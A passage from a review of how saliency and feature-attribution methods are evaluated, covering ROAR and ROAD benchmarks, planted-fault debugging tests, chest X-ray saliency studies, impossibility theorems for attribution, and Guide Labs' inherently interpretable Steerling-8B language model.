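|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | 66.65% |
| 90%, at random | 63.53% | 38.12% |
| 90%, by Sobel filter | 65.94% | 44.33% |
| 90%, by gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% |
| 90%, by Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% |
| 90%, by Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% | 59.76% |
| 90%, by SmoothGrad-Squared on the gradient | 11.09% | 12.40% |
| 90%, by VarGrad on the gradient | 10.41% | 9.23% |

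When Hooker and colleagues squared the basic maps without averaging, the results were only slightly better than random, so squaring alone does not explain the gain. They left open the question of why combining squaring with averaging works.

### A different network and redundant features

ROAR tests a retrained network, but the map is supposed to explain the original one. In the three-feature example, the original model relies on x₃ as much as on x₁, so a faithful explanation has to include both. ROAR gives no credit for x₃, because a retrained model can predict the label without it. ROAR measures how much information about the label is lost when the top-ranked features are removed, and uses this as a sign of what the original network used.

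Hooker and colleagues defend retraining by arguing that a network can learn that the constant grey value carries no information only if it is trained on it. Retraining addresses the problem of testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on, but the retrained network is still not the one being explained. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, accept that a test with retraining evaluates explanations for a type of network rather than for one trained copy, but a hospital that wants to know why its own network flagged a scan needs an answer about that copy.

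Redundancy in images is also a problem for this test. If a network recognises a dog by its ears and the map correctly highlights them, a network retrained without them may use the tail instead, and accuracy barely falls. Photographs are highly redundant. In the 2018 version of the experiment, networks still reached 45.40% accuracy on ImageNet with 99% of the pixels removed at random.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem for simple rules such as "A or D", where a model can check A and ignore D. They say one must recompute the importance scores after each retraining in such cases. They argue that deep networks do not need this because all of a network's features can contribute to a prediction. They add that the scale of their experiments ruled it out.

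Results on text cast doubt on that argument. Madsen and colleagues give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a method ranks "great" first and ROAR masks it, a retrained network can still predict the sentiment from "liked". Their Recursive ROAR masks a tenth of the words, retrains the network and uses it to recompute the scores before masking the next tenth, so a good method should rank "liked" highly in the next round. On long, repetitive health records labelled for diabetes, the gradient beat random masking only in the recursive version, with both deep networks they tested.

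Madsen and colleagues tested explanation methods on two networks, an LSTM with attention and the language model RoBERTa, using eight datasets. They scored each method by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve for a random baseline, as a percentage of the largest area possible. No method scored highest in every test. On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, Integrated Gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa but −13.9% with the LSTM, which is worse than random.

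ROAR requires a lot of computation, which is hard to avoid. Hooker and colleagues chose ResNet-50 partly because it trains in a reasonable time, but ROAR still needs a map for every training image and a new round of training for every fraction of pixels removed. The recursive version also needs new maps at every step.

### Information in the signs and in the holes

On Birdsnap, a network trained on only the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest reached 64.64% accuracy, and one trained on only the lowest-ranked 10% reached 65.02%. With a random 10%, accuracy was about 38%. This is puzzling because the pixels ranked least important should not be as informative as those ranked most important.

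One reason is that ROAR ranks pixels by signed score, so the lowest pixels are those with the most negative scores, not those closest to zero. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues show how such pixels can reveal the class. In a picture of a truck, for example, the wheels might be stronger evidence for "car" and so receive negative scores for "truck". After the rest of the truck is removed, a retrained network can still use the wheels to tell the truck from a bird or a dog. They also prove that a feature can raise a class's score yet lower its probability, if it raises the scores of other classes more.

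When they ranked pixels by magnitude instead, removing the top 90% according to Integrated Gradients left accuracy 6% lower than removing pixels at random. This agrees with what Hooker and colleagues saw when they squared the basic maps. The finding that these methods are worse than random therefore depends on how ROAR treats negative scores, though even with the signs removed, the methods did only slightly better than random.

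The holes left by removed pixels also contain information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method removes the object, but the retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the grey patch. To test how much this matters in practice, they trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full images.

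They express the problem in terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a class C, a mask M and a modified image x′,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines the accuracy that retraining can achieve. Only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixel values, should count. The mask adds I(C; M). The last term can offset this, but it falls to zero when the mask is visible in the image, as it is when the removed pixels are replaced with a constant grey.

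Text has the same problem. If a method removes "bad" only from negative reviews, any "bad" that remains indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make a method look worse than it is, but never better. The methods that did worse than random removal may therefore have done so partly because their masks followed the shapes of objects, which a random mask does not reveal.

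### ROAD

Rong and colleagues hide the removed pixels by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If some neighbours are missing too, they have to solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They also add a little random noise, which keeps a network from detecting the pattern.

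The new filling made the results more consistent. A good method should do well whether the most important or the least important pixels are removed first. With constant grey and retraining, the rankings of eight methods under these two orders had a correlation of −0.01, which the new filling raised to 0.61. It also made the rankings with and without retraining similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. They named the result ROAD, for Remove and Debias. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out, however, that the filling relies on properties of images, so ROAD does not work for other data.

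The new filling also changed the ranking of the methods. Among the variants of Integrated Gradients, plain SmoothGrad came first and VarGrad last in both removal orders, which nearly reverses the ROAR result. However, CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than those Hooker and colleagues used, and SmoothGrad-Squared still did well when applied to Guided Backpropagation.

### A preference for blurry maps

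Leaks and redundancy can explain why a good method fails ROAR, but success would still be fairly strong evidence that a method is good. Song, Cha and Seo (2026) challenge that evidence in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a workshop paper first posted in 2023. They blurred attribution maps before running the benchmark. Blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the network. Across three datasets, it still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

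Their small example shows how a map with no information about the model can score best. Two features are independent coin flips, and the label equals the first one. An attribution method gives the top rank to whichever feature the model relies on. If every map is replaced with one that always ranks the first feature on top, removing the top feature always removes the label's only source, so a retrained network can do no better than guess.

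In photographs, compact holes have a similar advantage. Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in CUB-200, another set of bird photographs. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed random pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle. When the missing pixels are scattered, the pixels around them show roughly what was there, while a rectangle can remove a whole head or wing. Song and colleagues also measured the total variation of each method's masks, which is low when the masks are smooth. It accounted for between 82% and 95% of the differences in accuracy among methods, depending on the dataset and the fraction removed.

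Removing the pixels that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared rank as most important leaves compact holes in the image. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Removing random pixels was therefore too weak a control, and part of VarGrad's lead must come from the shape of its masks.

Shape is probably not the whole explanation. With 30% of the pixels removed, VarGrad on Guided Backpropagation reduced Birdsnap accuracy to 24%, while a random rectangle of that size left 44% on CUB-200. The comparison is rough because the datasets and training differ, but it suggests that VarGrad also selects pixels in the right place. With 90% removed, both accuracies are about 5%. Finding the bird is useful, but a hand-drawn outline would also find it without any access to the network, so the ROAR result does not establish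 that VarGrad shows which parts of the bird the network used.

### ROAR and ROAD in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ROAR to support new methods, mostly on small problems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, despite the computation it requires. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), removing the half of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images that a new variant of Integrated Gradients ranks as most important lowers accuracy to about 30%, a larger drop than any competing method produces. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside such scores, so that readers can judge whether a method did better because its attributions were smoother.

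*AGOP-IxG* (2026) adapts ROAR to tabular data such as credit records. It averages the scores over all the training examples and replaces the same columns in every example. The pattern of replaced values then cannot reveal an individual's label, but the test evaluates one overall ranking of the columns instead of explanations of single predictions.

Others choose ROAD, which *H-Sets* (2026) uses to avoid the computation that retraining requires. *Learn to Rank* (2026) learns its rankings by optimizing a related deletion test, so it adds ROAD to check that the gains are not an artefact of that training. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, warns that scores from such benchmarks, including ROAD, vary with the model, the dataset and even the number of training epochs. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) uses ROAD only as a complementary check on explanations of satellite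 images of burned land, and says it reduces some of the artefacts of deletion but does not remove them all.

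## From testing explanations to finding faults and building interpretable models

By 2020, Adebayo was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he began to judge explanations by whether they help someone find a fault. Even when a saliency map depends on a network's weights and highlights pixels the network needs, its reader may not notice a fault in the network. With Been Kim and others, Adebayo planted faults in networks and checked whether explanations revealed them.

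### Planted faults

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 attribution methods on four faults. One was a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. The others were mislabeled training examples, weights accidentally reset to random values, and inputs unlike anything in the training data.

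For the spurious signal, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in the training set against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The maps highlighted those backgrounds, with SSIM scores of 0.78 to 0.98 (1 means identical) against a background mask weighted by the map each method gave for the background alone. They report similar evidence from a plain mask that treats the whole background as equally important, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that did best on ROAR, scored only 0.06 and 0.08 on it. The other methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70.

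The methods were worse at revealing wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped a tenth of the labels and compared each mislabelled image's map with the map for the same image from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps gave little sign of the error.

Resetting the weights repeated the 2018 randomization test with more methods. Guided Backpropagation failed again, and so did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the methods Kindermans helped to develop and which had passed the shift test. Their maps hardly changed when the upper layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof by Sixt and colleagues that helps to explain this. Sending a signal g back through many layers multiplies it by a matrix M, and in these methods M approaches the form uvᵀ as the layers accumulate. The result is then

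Mg = u(v·g)

The upper layers affect only g, so they can change the strength or sign of the map but not its pattern u.

For the last fault, Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. The gradient maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70 to those from a network trained on clothing, but the rank correlation of the scores was only 0.001. Someone judging the maps by eye could have missed that the network was the wrong one.

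They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the network's predictions and maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They rejected the networks with wrong labels, reset weights or unfamiliar inputs, but mostly because the predictions were wrong. For wrong labels, the median rating was 1 with the gradient and Integrated Gradients, and 2 with SmoothGrad.

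A network that relies on backgrounds can still name the right breed, so testers needed the maps to detect this fault. The median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the same three methods, against 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network. Most participants said the map did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended the network anyway. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on predictions they cannot judge. For example, a tester without medical training cannot check a diagnosis the way someone who recognises a beagle can check a breed label.

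### When the user does not know what to look for

In those experiments, the pictures used to test for the spurious signal contained it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder case. An engineer receives a network that relies on a hospital tag to detect arthritis in knee X-rays, and nobody has told her about the tag. If she examines only X-rays without the tag, no map can highlight it.

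They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, adding a signal (a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. To check that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had not assigned to that class and measured the fraction it then assigned to that class. They classed a network as spurious if this fraction was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

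The table gives the SSIM scores for networks that estimate age from hand X-rays, with the tag as the spurious signal. The first column measures whether the map highlights a tag the network uses. The second compares maps of untagged images from the spurious and normal networks, so a high score means the fault stays hidden. In the third, a high score means the map marks the tag as important although the network does not use it.

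| Method | Tagged image, spurious network, against a map of the tag alone | Untagged image, spurious against normal network | Tagged image, normal network, against a map of the tag alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Guided Backpropagation was the best method at finding a tag the network used, but it also raised the most false alarms. One would expect this of a method that draws edges, since a printed tag has sharp edges. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

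Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second column that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal. Only the score for Guided Backpropagation supports this directly. By their rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the other maps did differ between the two networks. But an engineer usually has only one network, and even with a second, she could not tell whether a difference came from a hidden tag or from ordinary variation between training runs.

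They also tested two other post hoc methods, which explain a finished model that was not designed to be interpretable. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies, and influence functions rank training examples by their effect on a prediction. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, but its scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal this reliance. Influence functions also required someone to choose an input containing the signal.

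In the user study, 200 people rated networks on the same five-point scale, and half of the conditions included a warning about possible spurious signals. Without the warning, the median rating of the spurious network was 3 among participants who saw any of the explanations and 4 among those who saw none, so the explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject it. With the warning, only participants who saw TCAV rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2. The warning also lowered the median rating of the normal network from 4 to 3 among participants who saw TCAV or no explanation.

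*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective even when the signal is unknown, and it proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation in that setting. This claim does not contradict the user study, because a score can detect traces of a fault that people overlook.

### Saliency maps on chest X-rays

Adebayo also contributed to a radiology study that appeared in 2021 as *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. In an earlier manuscript of the study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) evaluated eight methods on 10,675 X-rays from a pneumothorax (air around the lung) dataset and 14,863 from a pneumonia dataset. They tested whether the maps located the disease,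 changed when the weights were random, and stayed similar between two trainings of the same architecture and between two different architectures. No method met all four criteria.

They measured how well each map located disease by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a map ranks every diseased pixel above every healthy one. On pneumothorax, the best method was XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels. It reached 0.224, while a network trained to outline the disease reached 0.404. Averaging the outlines from other patients gave 0.142, and XRAI was the only method that did significantly better. On pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.519, compared with 0.465 for the average and 0.596 for a trained detector.

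XRAI nevertheless failed the randomization test on both datasets, while Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed. Arun and colleagues used a different pass mark from the 2018 test. A method passed if its maps before and after randomization were less alike than its maps of two different patients. This standard is easy to meet if a method gives similar maps for all patients.

Maps also varied between training runs. On pneumothorax, SmoothGrad maps from two networks with the same architecture had an average SSIM of only 0.176. But two networks can reach the same diagnosis in different ways, and accurate explanations should then differ. A network may also recognise pneumothorax from the chest tube used to treat it. An accurate map would highlight the tube and score badly for location, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge. The location results are therefore good evidence against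 using saliency maps to outline disease, but weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the networks.

Later radiology studies also found problems with saliency maps. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) used four criteria to test the maps on X-rays of the arm and hand, and concluded that they were not trustworthy. Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered chest X-rays so that a commercial prototype's performance fell by 8.6% while its saliency maps stayed the same. Experts asked to pick out altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time.

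### What attribution scores cannot establish

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques, Kim and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for caution. They studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input value, each value's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding an input value to different combinations of the others.

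Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants on income alone, and an applicant with an income of 10 wants to know whether earning more would help. The baseline income is 0. The model could be f(x) = 0.3x, or it could rise from 0 to 5 as income goes from 0 to 8, then fall by 1 for every further unit. Both models give 0 at the baseline and 3 at an income of 10, so by completeness both give income an attribution of 3, even though earning more would raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second.

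The theorem makes this general. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, some model has both. A user who must decide from the score whether a model has one behaviour or another therefore faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of ruling it out when it is absent. If a test is guaranteed to detect the behaviour in at least 80% of the cases where it is present, it cannot guarantee to rule it out in more than 20% of the cases where it is absent, a result that random guessing can match.

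The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user cares about, and that the possible models include suitable piecewise linear functions, as those of moderately large ReLU networks do. The result covers the worst case, and ordinary training might rarely produce the troublesome models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could be used to predict the effect of changing one input value. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did on images. But the image experiments changed one pixel at a time, so they provide little evidence about whether a map can find a tag made of hundreds of pixels.

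Other impossibility results hold for simpler models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), whose proof was checked in the program Lean, considers two equally good models that rely on two correlated features in opposite order. It shows that no ranking of the features can be faithful to each model, stable (the same for both models) and complete (always placing one feature first). This conflict also affects the X-ray study's requirement that separately trained networks produce similar maps.

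### Narrower uses for attribution

None of these results rules out every use of attribution. If a model is linear, or the user wants to know only the effect of a sufficiently small change, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model again. With n random trials over a range of size δ, the chance of detecting a change in output of size ε is

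1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L limits how steeply the output can change. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 trials detect the change about 90% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate roughly 20,000 trials for a similar detection rate.

Adebayo's 2022 study supports using maps to check a suspicion that a network relies on something visible in the image. A user who suspects a hospital tag should choose X-rays that contain it and compute the map for the class the tag indicates. Maps can also highlight a tag the network ignores, so a map alone doesn't show that the network uses the tag. A sensible next step is to add or remove the tag and see whether the prediction changes.

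Gradients can also help people choose which examples to inspect. *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2020), which Hooker co-wrote, ranks images by difficulty. It computes each image's gradients at several points during training, takes the variance at each pixel, averages it over the image and adjusts for differences between classes. Unlike VarGrad, this method measures how the gradient varies as the network learns. It may not expose a hospital tag, since the tagged images could rank as easy if the network learns the shortcut early. Hooker later led Cohere For AI, the research lab of the language model company Cohere, and co-founded the start-up Adaption Labs.

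### Building the explanation into the model

Another approach is to design the model so that its output can be divided up exactly. Google's list of residency papers includes an early example, *Intelligible Language Modeling with Input Switched Affine Networks* (2017), whose authors include the former resident Justin Gilmer. An affine function multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. In this network, each input xₜ selects the function that updates the internal state h:

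hₜ = W(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

If the state starts at zero, then after three inputs it is W₃W₂b₁ + W₃b₂ + b₃, with one term for each input. A linear output layer keeps these terms separate, so each input's contribution can be calculated directly rather than estimated.

Adebayo now pursues the idea with much larger models as co-founder and chief executive of Guide Labs. In his essay *Interpretable Intelligence*, which he revised in March 2026, Adebayo (2024) argues that reverse engineering finished models has produced plausible explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer. The company's main language model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters. In June 2026, Guide Labs also introduced a platform called Clarity.

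According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an automated system first labelled a corpus of more than a trillion tokens, or word fragments, with over 33,000 concepts such as "state elections" and "Mediterranean cuisine". Just before it predicts a token, the model rebuilds its internal state as a sum of labelled concepts, concepts it discovered itself and a leftover residual. The final layer is linear, so the score of a token y splits exactly into

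ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) that of the residual. If "Mediterranean cuisine" contributes 2 to a score of 3 for "olive", deleting that concept from the sum lowers the score to 1. The division is exact only for this last step. It does not explain why the layers below made the concept active, and Guide Labs says that the model is not fully transparent.

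For input attribution, the model replaces a token with a blank and measures the change in the score. Steerling-8B's original training includes blanks, so this test needs no retraining, unlike ROAR, and applies to the model it is meant to explain. Redundant words remain a problem, as they were for ROAR. The model can also retrieve similar training documents, but Guide Labs does not claim that those documents caused the output.

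A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. The linear sum partly rules this out, because every concept with a nonzero contribution affects the score. But a concept's label may still be wrong or incomplete, as in Guide Labs' example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender.

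Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that, on average, over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. That module also contains the concepts the model discovered itself, so the share that passes through labelled concepts may be lower. This qualifies the claim in Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that the design forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts.

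On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 51.6, while six comparable models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation average between 48.2 and 67.3. Guide Labs says Steerling-8B beats models with comparable training budgets. It beats LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, which used about twice the computation, but LLaDA 8B used about as much as those two and averages 61.8. The lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek also depends on one test of school mathematics, where Steerling-8B scores 44.4 and they score 13.1 and 17.4. Without that test, Steerling-8B averages 52.9 and falls behind both.

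The company's comparison of models trained with and without the concept module better measures how much interpretability worsens predictions. The module made predictions slightly worse, by a roughly constant amount across a thousandfold range of training computation. Guide Labs also found that its four measures of interpretability improved with scale, including how accurately the model detects concepts and how much of each prediction passes through them. These are the company's own measures, and they do not test whether the explanations help a person find a fault.

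Guide Labs claims a practical benefit in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), which traces harmful outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, to particular concepts and suppresses those concepts while the model runs. An outside study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), tested the same kind of control on Steerling-8B by replacing the activations of chosen concepts with set values. It also examined a conventional model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It concludes that such methods cannot correct language models' errors, even when the models represent the relevant information almost perfectly. Both findings could be right, because correcting a mistake is harder than suppressing a topic. The study also describes Steerling-8B's 33,732 labelled concepts as medical, although Guide Labs drew them from web text, scientific writing and code.
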